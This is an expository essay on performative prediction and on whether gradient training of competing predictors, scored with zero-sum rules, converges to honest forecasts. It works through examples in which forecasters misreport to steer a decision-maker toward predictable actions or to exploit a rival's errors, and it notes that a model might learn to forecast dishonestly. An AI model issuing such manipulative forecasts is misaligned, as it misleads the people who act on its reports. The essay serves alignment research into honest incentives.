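# Whether gradient training of competing predictors converges to the honest equilibrium

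## Predictions that change outcomes, and predictors scored against each other

A performative prediction is a prediction that changes the probability of the outcome it predicts. A navigation system that names the fastest road out of a concert fills that road with cars. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges the applicant more interest, which makes default more likely. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy can therefore do well either by judging the world correctly or by issuing the forecast that makes the world easier to predict. One proposed remedy is to score two or more forecasters against each other, so that a more predictable world gives none of them an advantage over the rest. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can gain by departing from it alone. But machine-learning systems start from more or less arbitrary parameters, which gradient training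 adjusts in small steps, and the existence of an honest equilibrium does not guarantee that these steps lead to it.

### Performative prediction

The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes sentences such as "I promise", which perform an act rather than describe one (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea into machine learning and gave it its standard mathematics. Its main tool is a map from a model's parameters θ to the distribution of data that results from deploying the model. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best predictor of the distribution it causes, so that retraining on the new data returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss of all models when each is evaluated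 on the distribution it causes.

A biased-coin example from the same paper shows how the two differ. In one version, the model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, while the true chance of heads is 0.7 + 0.2θ, so a higher forecast makes heads somewhat more likely. The stable value is θ = 0.25, where the forecast and the true chance are both 0.75. But the expected squared error is lower at θ = 1/3, at 0.183 compared with 0.188. The forecast there is 0.83 and the true chance is only 0.77, but the loss of accuracy is outweighed because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable.

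Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted mortality exceeds 70%. For one type of patient, mortality is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. Any forecast above 70% therefore leads to 20% mortality, and any other forecast leads to 90%. Under gradient training, the forecast swings back and forth across the threshold. The most accurate forecast is exactly 70%, which is just low enough to withhold the extra care, so a predictor that found it would cause the higher death rate. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that abrupt jumps like this commonly arise in the data when decision-makers choose actions by comparing a prediction with a cut-off.

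### Scoring rules that reward honesty

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is in. Write s(p, q) for the expected score of a forecast p when the true distribution is q. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the rule strictly proper if s(q, q) is greater than s(p, q) for every p other than q, so that reporting the true probabilities is the only best report. For an event that either happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0), the two most familiar examples are

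Brier score: −(p − y)²

Log score: log p if the event happens, log(1 − p) if it does not

With these signs, a higher score is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat scores as penalties, which is now the more common convention. They trace the subject to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

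A line of algebra shows why the Brier score cannot be played, and also where its protection ends. If the true chance is q, the expected score of a forecast p is

−(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The first term is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when p = q. The second doesn't depend on the forecast and measures how uncertain the event is: −0.25 for a fair coin, −0.09 for an event with a probability of 0.9, and zero for a certain event. Every strictly proper rule with finite expected scores splits the same way, as s(p, q) = G(q) − d(p, q), where G(q) is an honest forecaster's score and d is a measure of error that is zero only for the true forecast. Gneiting and Raftery prove that G is strictly convex for every such rule, and that every strictly convex G yields a strictly proper rule. If a rule treats all outcomes alike, G is therefore lowest when every outcome is equally likely and rises towards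 certainty.

If the forecast cannot influence q, the term G(q) is constant and doesn't affect what to report. Once the forecast can influence q, a forecaster can raise its score through G as well as through d, and the best report for one may not be the best for the other, as happened with the coin.

### A lone predictor and a choice between actions

Asking for conditional forecasts can keep a forecast from changing the outcome it predicts. The *principal*, the person or system that reads the predictions and acts on them, asks what will happen under each available action, then chooses one using a *decision rule*, a function from the reports to an action. If a forecast affects the world only through the principal's response, a forecast that already assumes a given response can't change the outcome it describes. In the hospital example, the honest forecasts would be 90% without extra care and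 20% with it, and both would be correct.

The trouble is that only one of the two forecasts ever meets a test. Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, illustrate this with two actions and a principal who wants a good outcome. The first action leads to it with probability 0.5, the second with probability 0.25. The principal takes whichever action has the better forecast, and a lone predictor receives the log score on that action. An honest predictor reports 0.5 and 0.25, the principal takes the first action, and the expected score is log 0.5, or about −0.693. Suppose the predictor instead reports 0.2 for the first action and stays truthful about the second. The principal now takes the second action, where the expected score is

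0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75 ≈ −0.562

The false report raises the predictor's score by 0.131 and halves the principal's chance of success. Observation can't show that the report is false, because it concerns an action that is never taken. The false report also scores better under the Brier score, at −0.1875 instead of −0.25. In the hospital example, the predictor could do the same by claiming that extra care would push mortality above 90%.

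Othman and Sandholm prove that no symmetric scoring rule fixes this when a single predictor advises a principal who takes the action that looks best. A scoring rule is symmetric if relabeling the outcomes leaves the scores unchanged. A principal who gives up symmetry can do better, for instance by rewarding the predictor in proportion to how good the result is, but must then assign a value to every outcome. Hudson regards assigning those values as the hard part of aligning AI systems with human wishes.

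Ordinary training on historical data doesn't reward a model for influencing anything, but Hudson lists four ways a model might still discover such reports. The model might search over possible predictions and pick the one with the highest expected score. Selection other than gradient descent might favour manipulative models, as when developers breed populations of models or when firms compete. A model trained only on historical data might generalise badly to a setting where its forecasts have effects. And developers might one day build powerful models by some process other than gradient updates.

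### Scoring predictors against each other

Hudson's remedy is to give each predictor its own score minus the average score of its rivals on the same action and the same outcome. For n predictors, with pᵢ(a) the report of predictor i about action a and q(a) the true distribution under that action, the expected score of predictor i when the principal takes action a is

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ(a), q(a)) − [1/(n − 1)] Σ s(pⱼ(a), q(a)), with the sum running over all j ≠ i

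The scores of all predictors add up to zero. With two of them, the split of s into G and d gives

S₁ = d(p₂(a), q(a)) − d(p₁(a), q(a))

The term G has dropped out, so a predictor's score is now its rival's error minus its own and does not depend on how predictable the chosen action is. In Othman and Sandholm's example, moving the principal from the first action to the second still raises an accurate predictor's log score by 0.131, but it raises an accurate rival's log score by the same amount, so the difference stays at zero.

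The principal also needs a way to handle conflicting reports. In Hudson's main result, the principal counts only the most favourable report on each action, then takes the action that looks best. Hudson calls this rule ISA-max, for "independent from suboptimal alternatives"; the preprint, *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), called it "optimistic". Under this rule, a pessimistic lie doesn't change the principal's choice if the rival tells the truth. If one predictor rates the first action at 0.2 and the other at 0.5, the 0.5 counts, the principal takes the first action, and the pessimist ends up 0.223 behind its rival.

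The theorem, as published at the AAAI conference, assumes that all predictors know the true probabilities q. If two or more such predictors are scored with the zero-sum score and the principal uses the optimistic rule, then all predictors reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the principal takes the action it would take with full information.

The proof relies on the fact that every predictor has an expected score of zero in any equilibrium. With two predictors, this is because either can guarantee a score of zero by copying the other's reports, whatever the principal does. Since the scores sum to zero, neither can then expect more than zero in equilibrium.

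Suppose some report makes an action look better than the best action truly is. The principal judges each action by the most favorable report about it, so it will take an overrated action. The other predictor could report truthfully on this action without changing the choice, because the principal still acts on the favorable report, and would then outscore its rival. Since that predictor could get a positive score, the situation was not an equilibrium.

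That rules out overrating, and a similar argument rules out underrating. If one predictor underrates the best action, its rival can report the truth about it. By the first step, no other action looks better than the best action does when described truthfully, so the principal will take the best action and the truthful rival will again score above zero. In equilibrium, therefore, the principal takes the best action and both predictors describe it correctly.

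Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only the zero-sum family can achieve this. The optimistic decision rule is less essential. With exactly two predictors, the principal can instead average the reports if its preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition called independence, and believing one predictor chosen at random also works.

The proof depends on the assumption of shared knowledge more than the paper's brief statement of it suggests. In both steps, a predictor switches to reporting the truth, which it can do only if it knows the truth. The cancellation removes G but leaves the predictors' errors, so a predictor that knows which action its rival is wrong about has a reason to steer the principal toward it. With the same two actions, suppose the rival mistakenly believes that the second has a chance of 0.05, when the true chance is 0.25. A well-informed predictor that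 reports honestly ties with the rival on the first action and scores zero. If it instead claims 0.51 for the second action, the optimistic principal takes that action, and the predictor's exaggeration is penalized less than the rival's underestimate. The predictor gains about 0.084, and the principal ends up with the worse action.

Economists encountered the same problem earlier in decision markets, where experts revise a public forecast one after another and are each paid for how much they improve on the previous forecast. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish on time. The market forecast is 60% for A and 80% for B, but an expert believes the correct figures are 70% and 80%. The expert can earn money only by correcting the figure for A, and only if the manager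 hires A, so the expert has an incentive to push B's figure below 70%. Here too, each expert's payment depends on a comparison with someone else's forecast, and a difference in what the experts know is enough to bring the manipulation back.

### Reports about actions that the principal does not take

Even with shared knowledge, the theorem determines only the reports about the best action. Forecasts for actions the principal never takes are not scored, so honesty about them does not change a predictor's score. Hudson calls this honesty *weakly* incentivised.

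The result is a range of equilibria. In the running example, suppose both predictors report 0.5 for the first action. For the second action, whose true probability of success is 0.25, each can then report anything from about 0.08 to 0.5 without giving the other a way to gain. Above 0.5, the second action would look better than the first. Below about 0.08, a rival could gain by reporting slightly more than 0.5 for the second action. The principal would then choose that action, and the rival would win because its report would be closer to the truth under the log score. Hudson notes that the choice of scoring rule affects how much false reporting can persist. Under the Brier score, the lower limit disappears, and both predictors can report that the second action has no chance of success.

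This is harmless for a principal who only wants to choose well, but it matters to anyone who wants to use the forecasts for actions nobody took, for example to train a second system.

An expert can be given a strict incentive to be honest about every action if each action has some probability of being taken. Chen and colleagues show that this condition is necessary in decision markets. Their simplest construction divides the score on the action taken by the probability of taking it, so the expert's expected score is the sum of the ordinary expected scores for each action. However, payments grow without limit as the probability of some action approaches zero.

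With two predictors on a zero-sum score, division is unnecessary. Start from any equilibrium and let the first predictor switch to the truth about every action. Its expected score becomes

Σ D(a) · d(p₂(a), q(a)), with the sum running over all actions a

where D(a) is the probability that the principal takes action a after the switch. No term is negative. If every D(a) is above zero, the total is positive unless the second predictor is right about every action. But no deviation from an equilibrium can bring more than zero, so the second predictor must be right everywhere, and by the same argument so must the first. Only the honest equilibrium remains.

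The principal can get some of this benefit without risking every action. Hudson shows that, under mild conditions on how the principal randomises, it can randomise over only the actions it would be willing to take if it knew the truth and still get strictly honest reports about all of them. In theory, the principal could instead follow a deterministic rule and always take an action on which the predictors disagree, if there is one. Honesty would still be the only equilibrium, but the slightest noise in the reports would make the principal take an arbitrary action.

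A strict incentive can still be very small. If the principal takes an action once in ten thousand decisions, the error in predicting that action's outcome adds only one ten-thousandth of its size to the expected score. Any positive incentive is enough in theory, but in machine learning, as Hudson remarks about the randomised rule of Chen and colleagues, arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of training data.

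### Equilibrium and convergence

Each of these theorems concerns a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In the honest equilibrium, every predictor reports the true probabilities. The definition of a Nash equilibrium does not cover how players reach one.

Gradient descent trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its loss. Each step uses a new batch of examples to compute the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a short distance the opposite way. When a single model trains on fixed data, these steps generally reduce one loss function. Two predictors with a zero-sum score have no shared loss whose steady fall would guarantee that training settles, because one's gain is the other's loss. Each updates its parameters to raise its own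 score while treating the other's current report as fixed, and then the other updates too.

Convergence is *local* if training approaches the equilibrium from every starting point close enough to it, and *global* if it does so from any starting point. Local convergence is a weak guarantee, since a freshly initialised network may be far from honest. Convergence can also apply to the final model or only to an average. In *last-iterate convergence*, the model at the end of training approaches the equilibrium. In *average convergence*, only the average over the whole run does. For example, a predictor that alternates forever between reports of 0.3 and 0.7, when the truth is 0.5, is right on average but wrong at every step. Developers normally deploy the last model, so a theorem about averages is of limited use to them unless they also store and mix the earlier ones.

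There are three separate questions: whether honesty is an equilibrium, whether it is the only one, and whether training converges to it. Hudson proves that honesty is an equilibrium, assuming shared knowledge. Whether it is the only one depends on the decision rule. There are many equilibria if the principal always takes the best-looking action, but only one if every action has some chance of being taken.

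Answering the second question does not answer the third. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one equilibrium, in which each player picks each move a third of the time, but simple learning rules can circle around it forever. Training can also converge when there are many equilibria, but it might settle on one where the reports about untaken actions are false.

Hudson explicitly leaves the third question out of the theory, analysing equilibrium behaviour "without concern about the ease of computing equilibria" because honest reporting is always an equilibrium. That is a good reason not to worry about whether an honest equilibrium exists, but it does not show that a pair of networks will find it. The theorem assumes that predictors know the true probabilities, whereas networks have to learn them from outcomes, and which outcomes they see depends on what they report. Hudson does train small networks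 on a zero-sum objective, but as an experiment rather than as part of the proof.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a single predictor converges to a stable point at a geometric rate if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount) and if a small change in the parameters causes only a small enough change in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. They extend much of the analysis to retraining by single gradient steps. However, the theorem doesn't cover competing predictors, and a principal who always takes the action that looks best violates its last condition, since an arbitrarily small change in a report can change which action they choose.

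## What the gradient does when predictions guide a choice of action

Gradients describe only gradual change, but a principal who always takes the best-looking action can switch abruptly between actions. So it is easier to start with a principal whose probability of taking each action varies smoothly with the reports, and then make the choice sharper. The calculations below come directly from the definitions of the score and the decision rule, not from a published proof.

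### Accuracy and steering

Take two predictors and outcomes that are either good or bad, so that each report is a single probability. D(a) is the probability that the principal takes action a, given both predictors' reports. Predictor 1's expected zero-sum score is

V = Σ D(a) · [s(p₁(a), q(a)) − s(p₂(a), q(a))], with the sum running over all actions a

and predictor 2's is −V. If predictor 1 changes its report on some action b, it changes its own score in case the principal takes b, and it also changes the probabilities of all the actions. The product rule separates these effects into two terms, which add up to the gradient ∂V/∂p₁(b):

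Accuracy term: D(b) · ∂s(p₁(b), q(b))/∂p₁(b)

Steering term: Σ [∂D(a)/∂p₁(b)] · [s(p₁(a), q(a)) − s(p₂(a), q(a))]

The accuracy term always pushes the report towards the true probability. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that the slope of a proper score is the curvature of G at the report multiplied by the gap between the true and the reported probability. The curvature is 2 for the Brier score and 1/(p(1 − p)) for the log score. If e₁(a) = p₁(a) − q(a) is predictor 1's error and e₂(a) is its rival's, the accuracy term under the Brier score is −2D(b)e₁(b). The bracket in the steering term is then e₂(a)² − e₁(a)², which is positive for actions on which predictor 1 is more accurate.

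For a lone predictor, the bracket would hold the predictor's whole score, including the part G that measures how predictable the action is. Suppose there are two actions, with true chances of success of 0.5 and 0.25, and the principal follows the logistic rule

D(1) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(m(1) − m(2))))

where m(a) is the reported chance of success for action a and β sets how sharp the choice is. At β = 10, a lead of 0.25 gets an action taken 92% of the time. At β = 100, the other action has a probability of about one in 70 billion.

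If a lone predictor starts out honest at β = 10, its accuracy term is zero but its steering term is not. Action 2 is more predictable, so the gradient is −0.044 on the report for action 1 and +0.044 on the report for action 2. These pushes compound because, as the report for action 1 falls, the principal takes that action less often, which weakens the accuracy term that would correct the report. If the gradient is followed to its end, the report for action 1 falls to zero, the report for action 2 ends at about 0.31, and the principal takes the worse action 96% of the time. Hudson describes the same compounding in networks trained without a rival. With two honest predictors and a zero-sum score, there is no such push because every bracket is zero.

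How the developer computes the gradient determines whether the steering term enters training. If the developer lets the principal act, observes the outcome and differentiates the score on that outcome, the update on average contains only the accuracy term, because it treats the action as given. Oesterheld and colleagues express this with a *stop-gradient*, which uses a quantity's value but treats it as a constant when differentiating. The steering term enters if the developer differentiates through a model of the principal's choice, as Hudson does, or uses a *policy gradient*, which varies the output at random and makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

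### Training against an identical copy

A developer can get a second predictor without training another model by using the first one twice. In a 2023 comment on the original proposal for zero-sum training, Treutlein saw no principled reason against this, since both players have the same loss function and the game has an equilibrium in which they play alike. Subtracting a model's score from itself would always give zero, so the developer has to treat the opponent's output as a constant when computing the gradient. The opponent is then called a *detached copy*.

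The model and its copy give the same report on every action, so every bracket is zero, and not only at the honest point. The steering term vanishes throughout training, whatever the decision rule, and leaves

∂V/∂p₁(b) = D(b) · ∂s(p₁(b), q(b))/∂p₁(b)

This is ordinary supervised learning in which the examples for each action appear in proportion to D(b). It is also the gradient for a lone predictor with a stop-gradient on the principal's choice. The identity holds for the parameters of a neural network as well as for reports, because the chain rule only multiplies each of these terms by the effect of a parameter on a report. Hudson notes that the two methods produce nearly identical gradients in practice. So if a model becomes honest when trained against an exact copy, that is evidence about supervised learning with a stop-gradient, but little evidence about competition between predictors.

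The two methods can still produce different results when something other than the gradient selects the model. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a search over training settings that keeps the settings with the highest total score. Such a search favours models that influence outcomes, even if every gradient step within each run ignores that influence. A search based on relative scores would not reward a model for making the task easier for both itself and its rival. To rank models, though, that search would need rivals that aren't exact copies, because a model always ties with its copy.

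### Two different predictors near the honest point

If the predictors differ, the steering term reappears. It is small when the predictions are nearly honest, because the brackets contain squared errors while the accuracy term contains the errors themselves. If all errors are about 0.01, the accuracy term is proportional to 0.01 and the brackets to 0.0001.

To test whether training returns to the honest point after a small disturbance, one differentiates the gradient once more. Suppose the decision rule is smooth. The cross-derivative, which measures how a change in predictor 2's report on action c alters predictor 1's gradient on action b, is

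∂²V/∂p₁(b)∂p₂(c) = [∂D(b)/∂p₂(c)] · s′(p₁(b)) − [∂D(c)/∂p₁(b)] · s′(p₂(c)) + Σ [∂²D(a)/∂p₁(b)∂p₂(c)] · [s(p₁(a), q(a)) − s(p₂(a), q(a))]

where s′ is the slope of the expected score in the report. At the honest point every slope is zero, because a proper score is at its peak there, and every bracket is zero too. All the cross-derivatives therefore vanish. Each predictor's own second derivative with respect to its report on action b is −2D(b) under the Brier score, and the mixed derivatives between its reports on different actions vanish.

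A small disturbance therefore dies away separately in each report. As long as every D(b) is positive, training that starts near the honest point converges directly to it, without the circling that occurs in games such as rock-paper-scissors, where the cross-derivatives are not zero.

Under the optimistic rule, where only the more favourable report counts, D has a kink wherever the two reports are equal, including at the honest point. The kink doesn't affect the argument as long as the slopes of D stay bounded, because they multiply squared errors. In a neural network, some parameter changes leave all reports the same, so training determines the reports but not every parameter. If a network is too small to represent the truth, some errors never disappear, so the cross-derivatives may not vanish and some rotation can return.

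Attraction can also be extremely slow. With the Brier score and small steps, the error on action a shrinks as

e(t) = e(0) · exp(−2D(a)t)

where t is the number of decisions times the learning rate. The error halves in time ln 2/(2D(a)). For D(a) = 0.5 this is 0.69, and for D(a) = 0.000001 it is about 347,000. At a learning rate of 0.01, that means about 69 decisions in the first case and 35 million in the second. Either way, the principal has to take the action about 35 times.

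The developer could divide each update by D(a), as Chen and colleagues do with their scores. This evens out the average speed of learning across actions, but with a learning rate of 0.01, the first update for an action with a probability of one in a million would be 20,000 times as large as the error it was meant to correct. A learning rate small enough to prevent this would make learning slow again.

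### How far the attraction reaches

In reply to comments on the proposal, Hudson agreed that gradient descent pushes predictors to close the gaps between them, but said that nobody knew how small those gaps had to be and that they might start out large. A short calculation gives a sufficient condition for the case of two actions, the Brier score and the logistic rule.

Suppose the principal averages the two reports on each action and no error is larger than E. A small rise in one predictor's report on action 1 raises D(1) by (β/2)D(1)D(2) times as much. The brackets for the two actions each lie between −E² and E², so they differ by at most 2E², and the steering term is at most βD(1)D(2)E². For a report on action 1 whose error is as large as E, the accuracy term has size 2D(1)E. It is therefore certain to win if

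E < 2/(βD(2))

and the corresponding condition for action 2 has D(1) in place of D(2). Since no probability exceeds 1, E < 2/β is enough for both. The largest error then shrinks continually, and both predictors approach honesty. The optimistic rule leads to the same bound.

This bound guarantees convergence if all errors start below 0.2 at β = 10, below 0.02 at β = 100, and below 0.002 at β = 1,000. Raising β makes the choice sharper, which shrinks the region where convergence is guaranteed and leaves little data on the less attractive action. Training might still converge from outside that region, because the bound assumes the worst combination of errors.

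Outside it, the gradient can push a report away from the truth. Suppose the true chances are again 0.5 and 0.25, and one predictor reports both correctly while its rival reports 0.5 and 0.05. The rival's accuracy term pushes its report on action 2 up. But a higher report would also make the principal more likely to take action 2, where the rival is losing, so its steering term pushes the report down. If the principal averages the reports and β = 10, the downward push is about half as strong as the upward one, and the rival learns at half speed. At β = 40, the downward push is twice as strong as the upward one, and the rival's report moves further from the truth.

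Under the optimistic rule, the rival's low report on action 2 has no effect on the choice, so its steering term there is zero and does not interfere with its learning. The better-informed predictor's steering term pushes its own report up. With β = 10 and the rival's report on action 2 held at 0.05, the informed predictor would settle at about 0.36 for an action whose true chance is 0.25. This overstatement raises the probability that the principal takes the action from 8% to about 17%, which gives the rival more data to learn from. As the rival improves, the informed predictor gains less from exaggerating.

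The direction of this push follows a simple rule. If f is the error of the more favourable report on an action and r is the error of the other, the bracket for the predictor with the more favourable report is

r² − f² = −(f − r)(f + r)

Since f is larger than r, the sign depends only on f + r. If the predictors are equally accurate about all other actions, steering therefore raises the favourable report when the two reports average less than the truth, so the underrated action gets tried more often. Steering lowers the favourable report when the two average more than the truth.

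This bears on Hudson's finding that a model trained against a slightly different version of itself unlearned manipulation faster than one trained against an exact copy. Hudson first guessed that this was because the principal had taken a wider range of actions during training. The published version instead suggests that small differences help when the gradient is stuck, because the more accurate predictor gains if the principal takes the action in question. Under the optimistic rule, the algebra supports both guesses, since this incentive leads the principal to take a wider range of actions. Under averaging, the two predictors' steering terms cancel in the average report, so this mechanism would not by itself make an underrated action more likely.

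### A principal who always takes the best-looking action

As β grows without limit, the logistic rule becomes the rule in Hudson's main theorem, under which the principal always takes the action that looks best. Treutlein, in a comment that grew out of discussions with Oesterheld, pointed out that a small change in a report almost never changes which action looks best. The slope of D is therefore zero except at exact ties, where D jumps and has no slope, so the steering term disappears. Gradient descent then improves the forecast for whichever action the principal currently takes, as it would with a stop-gradient, but does not make a better action look more attractive. Treutlein concluded that ensuring convergence would require building in some exploration of all the actions.

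Suppose action 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 and action 2 with probability 0.8, but both predictors report 0.5 for action 1 and 0.3 for action 2. The principal takes action 1. The accuracy term for action 1 is zero because both reports on it are correct, and the term for action 2 is zero because D(2) = 0. Training stops, and the principal keeps taking action 1 even though action 2 is more likely to succeed.

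This is not an equilibrium. If predictor 1 raised its report on action 2 to 0.8, the principal would take that action, and under the Brier score the predictor would gain

(0.3 − 0.8)² − (0.8 − 0.8)² = 0.25

But its expected score is zero for every report on action 2 below 0.5. Just above 0.5 the score jumps to 0.16, then climbs to a peak of 0.25 at 0.8. The gradient at 0.3 carries no information about the jump. Hudson's theorem rules out this pair of reports as an equilibrium because a predictor could raise its score by making a large change, but gradient training makes only small changes.

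Overrating an action is less dangerous, because the principal takes the overrated action and training on the outcomes corrects the reports. Suppose the true values are 0.5 for action 1 and 0.8 for action 2, but both predictors start by reporting 0.95 and 0.9. The principal takes action 1 until the reports on it fall to 0.9, then switches back and forth as the reports on both actions decline. When the reports on action 2 reach 0.8, they are correct, and the principal stays with that action. The reports on action 1 remain just below 0.8, so training has reached an equilibrium in which the principal takes the right action, but not the honest equilibrium.

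In general, training under this rule can settle on any action whose forecast is correct, provided that no other action is reported to be better. How often it settles on the wrong action depends on the starting reports. In the example with true chances of 0.5 and 0.8, a single model gets stuck on action 1 if it initially rates action 2 below both 0.5 and its own report on action 1. With starting reports drawn uniformly at random, this happens 37.5% of the time. The rate falls to about 22% with two independently drawn predictors and the optimistic rule, because one favourable report is enough to get action 2 tried. Real networks don't start with independent, uniformly distributed reports, so these figures only illustrate how optimism helps. A model and its exact copy don't get this advantage, because they share every starting error.

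### Getting out of the trap

The most direct remedy is exploration, in which the principal occasionally takes an action that doesn't look best. To escape the trap above, the reports on action 2 must rise from 0.3 to 0.5, after which the principal will choose action 2 without exploring. At a learning rate of 0.01, this takes about 26 trials of action 2 on average. If the principal tries action 2 in one decision out of a hundred, the predictors escape after roughly 2,600 decisions. If it tries action 2 in one decision out of a million, they escape after about 26 million.

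A reply in the discussion of the proposal stressed that exploration works only if training samples the rare actions. Exploration helps because the model is scored on its forecasts for those actions and changes as a result. A principal who merely commits to taking an action with probability 10⁻⁴⁰ satisfies the conditions of the equilibrium theorem, but no training run will include that action.

The same gap between equilibrium and training affects Hudson's proposal to randomise only over actions that the principal would be willing to take if it knew the truth. The principal doesn't know the truth, so it must judge from the reports which actions qualify. If it explores only actions rated within 0.1 of the best, then in the trap it never tries action 2, which falls outside that range. A predictor could profit by reporting the true 0.8 and bringing the action back into consideration, so the trap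 is not an equilibrium, but gradient training doesn't find this change because the slope there is again zero. To escape the trap, the principal would have to use something other than the current reports to choose which actions to explore.

The disagreement-seeking rule, under which the principal takes an action on which the predictors disagree, works better for training than for making decisions. If random noise makes the two reports on action 2 differ even slightly, the principal takes that action and both predictors learn from the outcome. A developer could use the rule during training and drop it afterwards, though the principal would take many poor actions during training. If one predictor is an exact copy of the other, they never disagree, so the rule has no effect.

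Exploration is easy in a simulation, but it can do harm when the actions affect people. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (2018) lists lending, drug trials and the prediction of reoffending as settings where exploring means sacrificing one person's well-being for the possible benefit of others. For actions with catastrophic results, even a single trial may be unacceptable.

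Treutlein also suggests replacing gradient descent with a method that can make large changes, such as a random search over reports. If predictor 1 tried reports for action 2 drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, half of them would exceed 0.5, and all of those would beat the rival's 0.3. Small random changes are much less effective. If they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, a jump from 0.3 to above 0.5 happens about once in 32,000 tries. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a method with a similar effect, in which a model learns from randomly sampled predictions to estimate the score of every possible prediction, then chooses the one with the highest estimate.

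Such methods respond to the whole game, so the zero-sum score matters. With an ordinary score, they would also find the false reports that steer a principal towards predictable actions. Treutlein points out that the optimum keeps its honesty properties under the zero-sum score. This holds only if the predictors share the same knowledge, since a wide search would otherwise also find exaggerations that gain from a rival's errors. Searching over the reports of a large network, which forecasts many different situations, is also far harder than searching over one number.

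Differences between the predictors can also cause problems. When someone suggested that developers train a model against slightly perturbed versions of itself, Hudson warned that small perturbations can have discontinuous effects, and that predictions might become distorted in anticipation of them.

Treutlein mentions in passing one remaining hope, that the model generalises correctly to actions nobody has tried. A network uses the same parameters for many situations, so training on an action's outcomes in one situation may also change its forecasts for that action in others. Suppose a hospital never gives a treatment to one group of patients but often gives it to another, and the network's forecasts for the two groups move together. If the treatment works well for the second group, the forecast for the first may rise far enough for doctors to try it. If it works badly for the second group,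 the forecast for the first stays low even if the treatment would have helped them, and no outcome corrects the error because they never receive the treatment.

Oesterheld and colleagues also warn, more generally, that a model trained with the right incentives may still pursue a different objective in new cases. In replies to comments, Hudson accepted that a model could learn that people avoid any action it describes as disastrous, and then use this to make dishonest forecasts. But Hudson thought it somewhat more plausible that training would produce a model that pursues the zero-sum score itself, or something close to it. Such a model could work out the report of 0.8, which the gradient does not lead to, but it would also notice any chance to exploit a rival's mistakes.

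## What the gradient does when the published forecast moves the outcome

Conditional forecasts separate a prediction from its effects, but many forecasts are unconditional. For example, a newspaper publishes the probability of a bank run, and some depositors withdraw their money after reading it. The forecast here affects the outcome directly, without a principal choosing from a list of actions. If p is the published probability, then f(p) is the probability of the event once people have responded to p.

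### Accurate forecasts and high-scoring forecasts

A forecast p is a *fixed point* if f(p) = p, meaning it is still accurate after people react to it. Oesterheld and colleagues use this as their standard of honesty for published forecasts. They show that under a strictly proper scoring rule, the fixed points are exactly the performatively stable forecasts, which need not be the performatively optimal (highest-scoring) ones. Every continuous f has at least one fixed point, and it has only one if the absolute value of its slope is always less than 1.

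Their example of a bank run uses the response

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 10% or 90% has an expected score of −0.09, and a forecast of 60% has −0.24. A lone predictor that maximises its score would choose none of them. It would announce a run with certainty, which raises the true probability to 94.6% and the expected score to −0.054. The forecast is wrong by 5.4 percentage points, and it has made a run almost inevitable.

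The slope of the expected score shows why honest reports are so rarely the best ones. At a fixed point p*, a small change in the report costs almost nothing in accuracy, and the slope is

G′(p*) · f′(p*)

where G is again the score of an honest forecaster. The product is zero only if a small change in the forecast has no influence, or if G happens to be flat at p*, as the Brier score's is at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues turn this into a theorem. If nature draws f at random from a sufficiently smooth distribution, then almost surely no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both a fixed point and the best report.

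They also bound the size of the error. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, the best report differs from the true probability by at most the maximum slope of f times the report's distance from 50%. The coin in the first section has a slope of 0.2 and a best forecast of 0.833, so the bound is 0.067, which equals the actual error. In a simulation with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated linear responses, the distance between the best report and the true distribution averaged 0.10.

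For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that shrink this error, bringing the best report as close to the truth as one likes. However, the penalty for a given mistake under these rules varies exponentially with the probability being forecast, so a model trained on one might be far less accurate near 50% than near 67%. They also prove that, with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength.

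### Training on outcomes as they arrive

Suppose the developer publishes a forecast, waits for the outcome and differentiates the score on that outcome. The update then leaves out the forecast's influence on the event. It is the same stop-gradient as in the previous section, placed on f(p) instead of on the choice of action. Under the Brier score, the average gradient is

−2(p − f(p))

which is zero only at a fixed point. If the event happens more often than the forecast implies, the forecast rises, and if it happens less often, the forecast falls. With small steps, training settles at a fixed point where the slope of f is below 1 and moves away from one where the slope is above 1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove local convergence for strictly proper rules in general, provided that the forecast's influence near the fixed point is weak enough.

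The starting point determines which fixed point training reaches. In the bank example, f has a slope of 0.4 at 10%, 1.225 at 60% and 0.64 at 90%. Training that starts below 60% converges to 10%, and training that starts above 60% converges to 90%. A bank run is therefore unlikely if the model starts at 59% and likely if it starts at 61%, though the final forecast is accurate in both cases.

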